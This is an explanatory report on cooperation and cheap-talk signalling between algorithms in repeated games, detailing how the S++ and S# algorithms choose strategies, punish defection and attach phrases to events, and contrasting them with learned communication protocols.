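# Designed and Learned Signalling for Cooperation Between Machines

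## Repeated games, cheap talk and the question asked

Computer programs now act on people's behalf in dealings with other people's programs. Driverless cars share junctions, and trading algorithms share markets. Two such programs both gain if they cooperate, but either may gain more by exploiting the other. In experiments, people in this position cooperated more when they could talk before acting, even if nothing held them to what they said. Researchers who work on signalling between machines study whether the same is true of programs, and where the programs' messages should come from.

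Agents can use a designed protocol, in which people write the messages in advance and specify what they mean and how they affect the agents' behaviour, or a learned protocol, in which agents start with meaningless symbols and find a use for them through training. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, took the design route with S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an algorithm that plays the same game with a partner for many rounds and chooses its messages from a fixed list. Two copies of S# cooperated more consistently than two people did. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, noted that engineers had designed much of this signalling, and asked whether a learning algorithm could develop it by itself. The difficulty of doing so depends a good deal on the games.

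### Three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In Chicken, which takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other, to cooperate is to swerve and to defect is to drive on. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment with agents built on language models, uses the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 for both games, which makes them easy to compare:

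| First player, second player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Defects, cooperates | 5, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who follow this reasoning earn 1 each, when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

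Chicken swaps only the two worst payoffs, so the best reply to a driver who will not swerve is now to swerve and take 1 instead of 0. Leaving random play aside, a single round therefore has two stable outcomes, (5, 1) and (1, 5), and each player prefers a different one.

In some games the players do best by taking turns. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), a companion study to the work on S#, used one called the Alternator Game. Each player has three actions, which makes nine possible outcomes. One outcome pays the first player 100 and the second 40, and another reverses these amounts. No single outcome gives both players more than 40, but players who alternate between these two average 70 each. Alternating requires some restraint, because the player whose turn it is to take 40 could get 70 by switching to another action, which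 would cut the partner's payoff from 100 to 35. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the S# study, describes a richer game with the same structure. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each holds three. An even split earns each player 18 points. Letting one player have the best set earns that player 40 and the other 10, so players who swap roles from round to round average 25.

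### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds, so a choice in one round can bring reward or punishment later. Suppose that after every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a chance *p* of another, and that both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for ever. Each player earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects instead earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. Milder rules can also sustain cooperation. The most famous is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

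The threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they both know, they both defect in that round, because no later punishment is possible. That removes the threat from the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Oudah and colleagues therefore ran their games for 50 rounds without telling the players the number.

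A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to follow the harsh rule. It is also an equilibrium for both to defect permanently, since cooperating alone only loses points. There are many more equilibria between these two. For example, the players might alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only the first player defects, for averages of 4 and 1.5. This arrangement holds if both players are sufficiently patient, because even the second player does better than the 1 per round that follows if it collapses. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that with enough patience, players can sustain any feasible averages that leave each of them better off than the worst the other can impose.

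Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Aréchar, Dreber and colleagues note in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, an experiment on communication between people, that repetition can add equilibria but cannot remove any, and that people do not always cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. An algorithm has to settle on one equilibrium with a partner whose plans it cannot see, and Crandall and colleagues list the "potentially infinite" number of equilibria among the reasons why algorithms so often fail to cooperate.

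### Which outcome counts as cooperation

Cooperation has a clear meaning in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a vaguer one in the Alternator Game. Crandall and colleagues define mutual cooperation in their studies as playing the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the partner does.

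In the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting but only 0 by cooperating, so the maximin value is 1 for both. Mutual cooperation scores (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. Taking turns exploiting each other gives each player an average of 2.5 and scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The lopsided deal with averages of 4 and 1.5 scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and mutual defection scores 0. No mixture of outcomes scores more than 4, so the solution is to cooperate in every round.

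Chicken is less clear-cut because two solutions can tie. A player can guarantee itself 1 by swerving, and mutual swerving again scores 4. Alternating between (5, 1) and (1, 5) also averages 3 each, so it scores 4 too. Raising the top payoff from 5 to 6 keeps the ranking of outcomes the same but makes alternating score higher than mutual swerving. With the payoffs Oudah and colleagues used (0, 33, 84 and 100), mutual swerving scores much higher than alternating. Crandall and colleagues point out in the preprint that the solution depends on the actual payoffs and not only on their order. Two cooperation rates in Chicken are therefore comparable only if the payoffs are comparable.

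The definition has worked reasonably well as a measure. In the third user study with S#, the share of rounds in which a pair played the Nash bargaining solution correlated at 0.909 with players' payoffs.

### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and do not bind the sender. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), a theoretical paper on repeated communication, defines it most briefly, as messages that "do not enter the payoff functions". Cao and colleagues add that such messages are unverifiable, because nothing ties them to the sender's private choice, and that the sender may lie. Cheap talk therefore differs from a commitment such as an enforceable contract to cooperate, which changes the game in a way that a mere promise does not.

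In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a promise should be worthless, because a player who means to defect wants the partner to cooperate just as much as an honest player does and will make the same promise. Talk can be more useful over many rounds. Players who face many equilibria can use it to agree on one, or to settle who takes the 100 first in the Alternator Game. After each round, a partner can also compare the promise with the action and punish a broken promise.

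Crandall and colleagues added talk to the repeated game. At the start of each round, each player picks any number of messages from a fixed list, possibly none, and sees the partner's selection only after sending its own. Then both act. In S#, each item on the list is a speech act, an utterance that does something, such as proposing, threatening, praising or forgiving. MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* reports that there are 19 phrases, including "Give me another chance" and "Do as I say, or I'll punish you".

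### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward in future. Formally, it tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. In a repeated game, γ has the same effect as the chance *p* of another round, in that future punishment matters more the closer it is to 1. The programmer supplies the reward but doesn't specify how the agent should behave or, if it can send symbols, what they mean.

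Agents of this kind usually fail to find cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it is an equilibrium and has three times the payoff of mutual defection. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents with random starting policies, each improving its own expected return independently, learn to defect with high probability. A well-known weakness of such learners is that each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, even though the other is also learning.

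S# also learns, and Crandall and colleagues call it a learning algorithm. During play, it learns which of its ready-made strategies to follow with its current partner, but it never learns what its phrases mean or how to respond when it hears one.

### The question

Cao and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to divide a pool of items. They found that self-interested agents made no use of a free message channel, while agents rewarded for their joint success did. They wanted to find a way to get self-interested agents to use cheap talk, and they called the results with S# encouraging. But they described its signalling as "heavily engineered", because people had defined the speech acts in advance and "deterministically hard-coded" their effects on the agents' behaviour. They wrote that it would be interesting to see whether a learning algorithm "can discover the same result".

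This description of S# is fair in substance, but "deterministically" is slightly too strong. According to Oudah and colleagues, S# voices its phrases with a probability that depends on how often the partner has followed its proposals, although people wrote that rule too.

The learning algorithm that Cao and colleagues suggest, cited as "Foerster et al. (2017)", is opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), a method in which each agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other learns. Pairs of self-interested LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without exchanging any messages. The suggestion was therefore to see what a learner that could already cooperate without messages would do if it could send them. The citation is easy to confuse with a 2016 paper that also has Jakob Foerster as first author, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent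 Reinforcement Learning*, whose title seems to fit but which deals with teams that share a common goal.

Foerster and colleagues wrote that the designers of several earlier algorithms had coded reciprocity in directly, and that this limited how general the algorithms could be. One of their examples was M-Qubed, which was earlier work of Crandall's. The criticism is harder to make of S#, whose designers tried to make its strategies and phrases independent of any particular game. But a designer still has to foresee what will be worth saying, and a learner might find something that no designer thought of.

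What would count as "the same result"? There are at least four candidates, and success on one does not bring the others with it.

The simplest measure is the rate of mutual cooperation, which is the share of rounds in which two learners play the Nash bargaining solution. This can be compared with the rate for two copies of S#. LOLA agents can cooperate without messages, so a high rate alone would not show that messages had helped. Testing that requires comparing the rates with and without messages. Crandall and colleagues could do this for S# because without messages it reduces to an older algorithm, S++.

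Crandall and colleagues also wanted cooperation quickly, within a few rounds, because people will not wait for thousands. S# starts with a description of the game and can learn about its partner only during play. A reinforcement learner has usually had a long training phase beforehand. Cao and colleagues trained theirs for 500,000 batches of 128 games, or 64 million games. Two agents may well cooperate from the first round after that, but any measure of their speed should include the training games.

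S# had to cope with partners, including people, whose behaviour it did not know beforehand. People can read its phrases because people wrote them. Two learners that have trained together may instead share a code that works perfectly between them but means nothing to another agent or a person, so their success together does not show how well either would do with an unfamiliar partner.

Finally, the phrase could refer to the protocol itself. S# proposes joint plans, threatens to punish departures from them, and announces forgiveness after the punishment. The question would then be whether learners given symbols with no initial meaning come to use some as proposals and others as threats. They might instead cooperate just as well with a much simpler protocol, such as a single symbol for "my turn".

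Cao and colleagues did not choose between these readings. Their remark directly follows the observation that communication can help agents cooperate, so they were probably thinking mainly of the rate of cooperation and the difference messages make to it. But their objection to hard-coding concerns the protocol.

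## How the S# algorithm chooses what to do

S# chooses its actions using an older algorithm, S++, which comes from Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014). A follow-up, *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014), extended S++ to games with several moves per round. S++ has a short list of experts, which are ready-made strategies or simple learners, and in each round it follows one of them.

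S++ computes the experts before the game begins. It then repeatedly sets aside those that look unable to earn enough, picks one of the rest, follows it for a few rounds, and revises how much counts as enough. S# adds speech to this cycle and narrows the choice further when the partner proposes a plan worth considering.

The list has to be short because the number of possible strategies is enormous. A player who rewards and punishes must consider past rounds. With two actions in each of |*S*| situations and |*H*| possible histories, there are on the order of 2^(|*S*||*H*|) strategies, even if the player never randomises. One of Crandall's test games, in which two players share a small electricity grid, has 2,033 situations without counting histories. No learner could try more than a tiny fraction of these strategies in 50 rounds, but it can learn something about a dozen or so experts.

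### Candidate plans

S++ receives a full description of the game: the actions each player can take, what both players earn from each combination of actions and, if a round has several moves, how each move changes the situation.

From the description S++ computes joint plans, which specify what both players should do. It treats the two players as if one person controlled both of them and wanted to maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs:

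*y* = ω*r*₁ + (1 − ω)*r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the payoff to S++, *r*₂ is the payoff to its partner, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. In the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma, the weighted sums at three values of ω are as follows, with the highest in each column in bold:

| Outcome | Payoffs (S++, partner) | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Only the partner defects | 0, 5 | **4.5** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
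| Only S++ defects | 5, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **4.5** |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three weights therefore give the plans (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). Mutual cooperation wins for any ω between 0.4 and 0.6. Mutual defection never wins, because mutual cooperation is better for both players.

S++ then adds plans that alternate between two of these solutions from round to round, which gives average payoffs of (1.5, 4), (2.5, 2.5) and (4, 1.5). The alternation that gives (2.5, 2.5) is worse for both players than (3, 3), but in other games, such as the Alternator Game, taking turns is the cooperative solution. S++ leaves out longer cycles because a partner would struggle to recognise them.

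When a round has several moves, the best move now depends on what it makes possible later. S++ handles this by solving a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The value of a pair of actions *a* in situation *s* is the weighted payoff now plus the expected value of continuing as well as possible:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *y*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)*V*(*s*′)

The sum runs over the situations *s*′ that might come next, *P* is the probability of each, and *V* is the value of the best pair of actions available in that situation. In the electricity game, ω = 0.1 gives payoffs of 11.3 and 40.0, ω = 0.3 gives 36.8 and 32.7, and alternating between these plans gives 24.05 and 36.35. The game is far more complicated than the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its plans also range from those that favour one player to those that favour the other.

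In the version that Crandall and colleagues tested with people, S++ keeps five plans. The first is the one closest to the egalitarian solution, which is (3, 3) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second gives S++ as much as possible while leaving the partner at least its maximin value, and the third gives the partner as much as possible while leaving S++ at least its own. The maximin value is 1, which rules out (5, 0) and (0, 5), so S++ selects (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). It then adds two plans whose payoffs are far from those of the plans already selected.

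### Thirteen experts

S++ turns each of the five plans into two experts. One is a follower, which plays its half of the plan in every round, whatever the partner does. The other is a trigger strategy, which offers the same plan but punishes the partner for departing from it.

Some of these experts are well-known strategies from game theory. The follower for (3, 3) always cooperates, and the trigger strategy for (3, 3) is a form of generous tit-for-tat. The trigger strategy for (4, 1.5) is a bully, which defects every other round and punishes a partner who doesn't cooperate in every round.

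A follower is useful when its partner is running a trigger strategy, because the best reply is then to go along with the partner's plan. Its weakness is that it never punishes, so it looks easy to exploit. Michael Littman and Peter Stone had earlier divided strategies for repeated games into leaders, which do well against partners that learn to respond to them, and followers, which do well against leaders. S++ includes both kinds because there is no way to tell in advance which it will need. When it plays a copy of itself, the two have to settle which one leads.

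Three more experts cover partners with whom no plan works:

- The maximin expert plays whatever guarantees its maximin value, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting.
- The model-based learner counts how often the partner has taken each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In Crandall's original version it keeps separate counts for each pair of actions in the previous round, so it can detect a partner that answers defection with defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, it soon learns always to defect.
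- The preventative expert, Bouncer, chooses the action that it expects to leave the two players' payoffs as close together as possible, however low its own may be. Crandall introduced it for partners that cannot recognise punishment. Many learning algorithms remember too little to connect a loss today with their own defection yesterday, so Bouncer tries to make defecting unprofitable in the first place.

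### The punishment calculation

If the partner departs from the plan, a trigger strategy punishes it by playing whatever minimizes the partner's best available payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The punishment stops once the partner has earned less in total since departing than it would have earned by keeping to the plan.

Suppose that the plan is (3, 3) and the partner defects once, then goes on defecting while S++ punishes it:

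| After | Partner's total | Total had it complied |
|---|---|---|
| The defection | 5 | 3 |
| One punished round | 6 | 6 |
| Two punished rounds | 7 | 9 |

After one punished round the partner has broken even, so S++ punishes it for one more. The partner is then 2 points worse off than if it had complied, and the trigger strategy returns to cooperating. If the partner cooperates during the first punished round, it earns 0 in that round, which leaves it with 5 points instead of 6, and the punishment ends a round sooner.

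Punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Over the same three rounds S++ earns 0, 1 and 1, when cooperation would have earned it 9 in total. The rule also needs enough rounds after a defection to make defecting unprofitable. A partner that defects in the second-to-last round still breaks even.

Greedy plans are much harder to enforce. Under (4, 1.5), the partner averages only 1.5 for complying, so it loses just half a point in each punished round. If it defects while S++ cooperates, it gets 5, which is 3.5 points more than its average under the plan, and S++ has to punish it for eight rounds to leave it worse off. Crandall's original paper gave this plan no trigger strategy. A partner that bases its choice only on the previous round's actions would not learn that accepting the plan was its best reply.

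Crandall made the rule more lenient for games with several moves per round, so that S++ retaliates only when a departure substantially lowers its own expected payoff. Chance can affect payoffs in such games, and a strict rule can start pointless cycles of punishment.

### Pruning and aspiration

S++ must now choose one of its thirteen experts. It gives each expert *e*ⱼ a potential ρⱼ, the highest average payoff it can expect from following that expert. In the original paper, the potential of a trigger strategy is what it earns if the partner makes the best reply, which is 3 for the offer of (3, 3). A follower's potential is the value of its plan while the partner seems to be playing the other half of that plan, and 0 otherwise. The potential of the maximin expert is the maximin value.

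S++ compares these potentials with its aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that it currently believes it can achieve. It considers only the experts that could reach this level:

*E*(*t*) = {*e*ⱼ ∈ *E* : ρⱼ(*t*) ≥ α(*t*)}

In this formula *E* is the full set of experts and *E*(*t*) is the set left in round *t*. S++ follows one of them for *m* rounds, earns an average of *R* per round, and updates its aspiration level:

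α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)*R*

The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1, and α changes slowly when λ is near 1. α starts at the highest potential of any expert, so S++ tries the most profitable possibilities first and lowers α only when they fail.

When choosing from the remaining experts, S++ keeps its current one if *R* is at least α. If *R* is below α, it keeps that expert with probability (*R*/α)ᵐ in the original version, and otherwise draws one at random. S++ therefore usually keeps an expert when *R* is just below α, but not when *R* is far below it.

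For example, suppose λ is 0.9 and *m* is 2, so λᵐ is 0.81. The only experts are three trigger strategies, with potentials of 4, 3 and 2.5, and the aspiration level starts at 4.

| Rounds | Plan offered | *R* | New α | Potentials still eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | (4, 1.5) | 1 | 3.430 | 4 |
| 3–4 | (4, 1.5) | 1 | 2.968 | 4 and 3 |
| 5–6 | (3, 3) | 3 | 2.974 | 4 and 3 |
| 7–8 | (3, 3) | 3 | 2.979 | 4 and 3 |

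At first only the bully is eligible. The partner refuses its plan and both players defect, so α falls to 0.81 × 4 + 0.19 × 1 = 3.43. This is still above 3, so the fair plan does not yet qualify and S++ keeps using the bully. Two rounds later α has fallen to 2.968 and the fair plan qualifies. S++ then keeps the bully with probability (1/2.968)², or about 0.11, and otherwise draws at random from the bully and the fair plan. In this run it draws the fair plan, and the partner accepts.

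When Crandall and colleagues simulated Chicken, two copies of S++ also opened greedily, trying to bully each other and turning to fair plans when that failed. Against a model-based learner, S++ kept bullying until the learner gave in. S, an older algorithm with the same selection rule but no pruning, failed to bully that learner consistently. S++ therefore cooperates when its attempts to get more have failed, and exploits a partner that lets it.

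The value of λ determines how long those attempts last. Crandall's original paper used 0.99, with games of 1,000 rounds or more. With λ at 0.99, an aspiration level of 4 would take 41 rounds to fall to 3 if S++ earned 1 in every round.

Crandall took the moving aspiration level from economics, where Karandikar and colleagues had used it in 1998 to explain how cooperation might evolve. In their model, a player repeats an action that meets its aspiration. S++ also uses the level to prune its list. More recently, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) adds an aspiration factor to an older rule that reinforces each choice in proportion to its reward.

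### Why S++ stays with cooperation

Once S++ earns 3 per round with an aspiration level α below 3, each update moves α closer to 3 but never past it. The payoff always meets the aspiration, so S++ keeps the same expert. The bully is still on the list with its potential of 4, but S++ does not return to it because the selection rule requires only a good enough payoff, not the highest possible one. Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option satisficing. Crandall and colleagues call the resulting behaviour loyalty and credit it with much of the algorithm's success.

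S++ sticks with its expert only while the partner reciprocates. If the partner defects once after a long spell of cooperation, and the trigger strategy punishes it for two rounds, S++ averages a payoff of 0.67 over the three rounds, while its aspiration level is close to 3. Under the original selection rule, it then has about a 1 in 100 chance of keeping its expert without a new draw. It may therefore drop the trigger strategy just when that strategy would resume cooperating.

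An ε-greedy algorithm, by contrast, usually follows the expert with the best record, but with a small probability ε it tries one at random. This is sensible when exploring does not change how the environment behaves. In Crandall's experiments, an ε-greedy algorithm called EEE explored about once in ten choices early in the game, and in two-action games it kept each expert it chose for four rounds. If it randomly picked the maximin expert while the players were cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would defect four times in a row. Its partner might then punish it or conclude that cooperation was not worthwhile.

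A deeper problem with minimising regret is that it can favour a strategy that earns less. An algorithm's regret is the difference between what its best expert would have earned against the partner's actual moves and what the algorithm did earn. Crandall's example is a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A player that always cooperates earns 60, but defecting against its partner's 20 cooperative moves would have earned 100, so its regret is 40. A player that always defects earns only 5 + 19 = 24. Its partner cooperated once and then defected 19 times, and no other strategy would have earned more against those moves, so its regret is zero.

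It is a mistake to hold the partner's moves fixed, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating with a defector. Crandall proposed another measure, disappointment, which compares the algorithm's payoff with what its best expert would have earned if the partner had reacted to that expert from the start. By this measure, the constant cooperator scores 0 and the constant defector 36. But an algorithm cannot calculate its disappointment during play, because that requires knowing how an unfamiliar partner would have reacted. No algorithm can guarantee a low score either, since a partner might, for instance, cooperate for ever only with players whose first 100 actions match a secret sequence. The aspiration level is a workable substitute because S++ can compute it from its own payoffs.

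In the follow-up paper, Crandall gave S++ and a regret minimiser called Exp3 the same experts and tested both in 500-round games against a range of algorithms. S++ averaged 24.43 in the electricity game and 23.21 in the block-sharing game, while Exp3 averaged 19.35 and 17.68. In the electricity game, S++ relied heavily on two experts, the model-based learner and the trigger strategy for the egalitarian plan, while Exp3 was still not concentrating on particular experts after 500 rounds.

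The satisficing rule explains only part of the algorithm's success. Crandall had earlier added pruning to EEE, Exp3 and another standard algorithm, UCB1, and all three improved substantially. In a tournament of random games, there was no statistically significant difference between the payoffs of pruned EEE and S++ over the first 1,000 rounds. Crandall argues that an algorithm that runs through many experts is "incoherent to associates", who cannot tell what it requires of them. Pruning makes its early behaviour easier to interpret, and that seems to matter more than the exact rule for choosing among the remaining experts.

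### What the designer supplies and what S++ learns

Before the first round, the designer supplies both players' payoffs, the method for computing candidate plans, the punishment rule, the three other experts, and the rules for pruning and selection. During play, S++ learns how much it can expect from this partner and which expert to follow. The model-based learner also learns the partner's habits. But S++ never invents a plan, so it could never propose a three-round cycle, even in a game where that was the best arrangement.

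Results from the electricity game suggest that the supplied plans and punishments account for most of the cooperation between two copies of S++, and that learning helps mainly with other partners. In this game, each player has one task worth far more than the rest, and can complete it only if the other holds back. Two copies of a model-based learner that ignored history never found this arrangement, and neither did two copies of CFR, a regret-minimising method known from poker. FolkEgal, which learns nothing but computes the egalitarian plan and enforces it with a trigger strategy, averaged 33.3 with its own copy, slightly more than the 32.2 of S++. Against the weaker half of the field, however, FolkEgal averaged 12.8 and S++ averaged 20.9.

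The supplied payoffs do not have to be exact. Crandall added random errors to each algorithm's estimates of its partner's payoffs, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors hurt algorithms built around a single computed plan, but affected S++ only slightly, probably because it had several plans to fall back on.

Crandall's earlier algorithm M-Qubed learns from experience instead of computing plans in advance. When M-Qubed and S++ both had accurate payoffs, M-Qubed earned substantially less than S++ in the first 100 of 50,000 rounds, but about as much in the last 1,000.

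## How S# speaks, and what it does with what it hears

S# extends S++ with rules for sending phrases and a rule for using the partner's. The experts are the same in both algorithms.

The designers wanted the phrases to work in any game, to match what S# was actually doing, and to make sense to a person. This would be hard with most learning algorithms. A neural network that has learned to cooperate stores its strategy as numbers, and nobody can easily identify which ones represent "I am punishing you". S++ was easier to put into words because it already uses ideas that people apply to each other, such as expectations, fairness, punishment and forgiveness. A trigger strategy contains an offer and a punishment phase with a definite start and end, so S# can announce the offer and say when the punishment starts and ends.

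### A phrase for each event

S# builds a finite-state machine for every expert. A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules about which events lead from one state to another. S# uses Mealy machines, a type that produces an output with each transition. The events include the partner keeping to the plan, and the outputs are phrases.

Crandall and colleagues published the state machine for a trigger strategy whose plan repeats the same actions every round. It has nine states. In seven of them S# expects the partner to follow the plan, and the other two deal with punishment and forgiveness.

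The machine starts by making the offer and threatening to punish a partner who doesn't go along with it. If the partner complies, the machine praises it. If the partner departs from the plan, the machine complains, and its next step depends on whether the partner gained by departing. In Chicken, for example, a partner who drives on when the plan was for it to swerve may crash and get 0 instead of 1, in which case it hears only the complaint. If the partner did gain, the machine announces a punishment and enters the punishment state, where it gloats until the partner has lost enough. It then expresses forgiveness and goes back to making the offer.

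Press reports quoted several of the original phrases. Some come from BYU News, the news service of Crandall's university, and others from a news article in Science (2017) and from MIT Technology Review. Their wording fits the events closely. The last column gives the wording that Oudah and colleagues later wrote for a version of S# without emotions:

| Event | Phrase from the original S# | Unemotional version |
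|---|---|---|
| S# makes an offer | "Do as I say, or I'll punish you" | "u will get punished if u don't follow this plan" |
| The partner complies | "Sweet. We are getting rich!" | Silence |
| The partner departs from the plan | "Curse you!" or "You betrayed me" | "that was not what I expected" |
| The departure paid | "You will pay for that!" | "I will punish u for this" |
| S# has punished the partner | "In your face!" | "I punished u" |
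| The punishment ends | A phrase of forgiveness | "I am done punishing u" |

The machines attach phrases to events, so Oudah and colleagues could rewrite the phrases without changing the strategies. They gave S# four personas. Spock is unemotional. Carnegie, named after Dale Carnegie, who wrote *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, apologises to its partner after punishing it, while Biff insults the partner instead. Thumper receives its partner's proposals but never sends anything. The other three have several wordings for most events, some of them blank, so that a person is less likely to notice that their partner is a machine.

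S# makes an offer by filling in the actions in a template. In the version Oudah and colleagues used, S# can propose always playing one pair of actions, alternating between two pairs, or playing a certain pair in the next round. In games with one move per round, the first two templates cover every plan S++ computes, because its plans repeat every one or two rounds.

The other experts use different machines. A follower never punishes, so it never needs to announce a punishment or forgive its partner. S# can also announce that it is changing its strategy, so the partner knows that S#'s earlier offer may no longer stand.

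### An exchange in five rounds

Suppose S# plays the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma and follows the trigger strategy for mutual cooperation. Its partner cooperates once, defects twice, and then goes back to cooperating. The phrases come before the actions in each round, so S# can only comment on a defection at the start of the next round.

| Round | What S# sends | S# plays | Partner plays | Payoffs (S#, partner) |
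|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer: always cooperate. Threat | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Praise | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Complaint. Announcement of punishment | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Gloating | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Forgiveness. The same offer again | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |

The partner gained by defecting in round 2, so S# punishes it for two rounds, which is enough to leave it worse off than if it had complied. Each player finishes the five rounds with 12 points, but would have had 15 if the partner had cooperated throughout.

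The phrases matter most in round 4, when S# defects against a partner that has gone back to cooperating. Without any words, this looks like exploitation, and a partner playing tit-for-tat would defect in round 5, just as S# returned to cooperation. The announcement in round 3 lets the partner interpret the defection as continued retaliation for round 2. With its forgiveness message in round 5, S# then signals that cooperating will benefit the partner again.

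This exchange goes smoothly because S# keeps the same expert for all five rounds. But S# averages only 2 points in rounds 2 to 4, so if its aspiration level is close to 3, it may draw a different expert. That expert has its own machine and its own offer, so the forgiveness may never come. The partner can make this less likely by proposing cooperation itself.

### How a proposal narrows the choice

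When the partner proposes a plan, S# looks for experts whose own plan matches it. In games with one move per round this is a simple comparison, because both plans are sequences of action pairs. The matching experts form the set *E*_cong(*t*), where "cong" is short for congruent. S# then chooses from

*E*(*t*) = {*e*ⱼ ∈ *E*_cong(*t*) : ρⱼ(*t*) ≥ α(*t*)}

Here ρⱼ is the potential of expert *e*ⱼ and α is the aspiration level. The rule is the same as in S++, except that the experts must come from *E*_cong(*t*) instead of the full set *E*. If no expert passes both tests, S# drops the first test and chooses as S++ would, in effect ignoring the proposal.

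The three trigger strategies from the earlier S++ example, with potentials of 4, 3 and 2.5, show how much difference a proposal can make. Suppose the partner proposes mutual cooperation from the start. The matching expert has a potential of 3, but the aspiration level starts at 4, so the set of qualifying experts is empty and S# keeps trying to bully its partner. Four rounds later, the failed bullying has lowered the aspiration level to 2.968. Only the matching expert now qualifies, so S# is certain to choose it. In the same position, S++ had only a 44% chance of switching to that expert, because it could keep the bullying expert or draw it again.

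S# won't accept a deal it would otherwise have ruled out just because its partner proposes it. Only payoffs change the aspiration level, so a partner can lower it by refusing to be bullied, but not by arguing. Once several plans are good enough, though, S# uses the partner's proposal to choose among them. With an aspiration level of 2.4, all three strategies in the example would qualify, and S# would choose at random if its partner stayed silent.

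The formula also takes no input except a proposed plan, so the partner's threats, praise or insults do not affect which experts pass the filter. In the first study by Oudah and colleagues, people could write up to 30 messages of their own in each game, but they had to use the ready-made templates for proposals.

S# also answers proposals. Both players send their messages before seeing the other's, so S# answers a round late, which is why it says "I accept your last proposal". Oudah and colleagues distinguish two reasons for refusing a proposal, that it seems unfair and that S# distrusts the partner. The Carnegie and Biff personas word these refusals differently, so the partner can tell whether it needs to make a better offer or start keeping its promises. The Spock persona gives the same flat refusal in both cases.

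### Partners who break their promises

The filter gives S# a weakness that S++ does not have. Crandall and colleagues describe a partner in the 0-1-3-5 game who keeps proposing mutual cooperation but does not follow through. S# would accept the proposal and act on it whenever its aspiration level is 3 or less.

Suppose that the partner defects in every round. The proposal matches two experts, the follower that always cooperates and the trigger strategy for the same plan. The results against this partner would be:

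| Expert | Average for S# | Average for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Follower for mutual cooperation | 0 | 5 |
| Trigger strategy for mutual cooperation | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Maximin expert, which always defects | 1 | 1 |

The trigger strategy does badly because it keeps forgiving. It cooperates for one round, punishes for two, and then cooperates again, and the partner defects again. The maximin expert would do better, but it has no plan that matches the proposal, so the filter excludes it. A falling aspiration level doesn't help either, because both matching experts could in principle earn 3, and they pass more easily as the level falls.

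An honest cooperator would earn 3 per round. The dishonest partner would earn more only if S# uses the follower in more than a quarter of its rounds. In Crandall's original version of S++, a follower's potential drops to 0 when the partner does not seem to be playing its half of the plan. That would leave only the trigger strategy, and the dishonest partner would earn less than an honest one. This may be why Crandall and colleagues say only that the partner could exploit S# "to some degree for a period of time". S# would still earn less than it could by defecting throughout.

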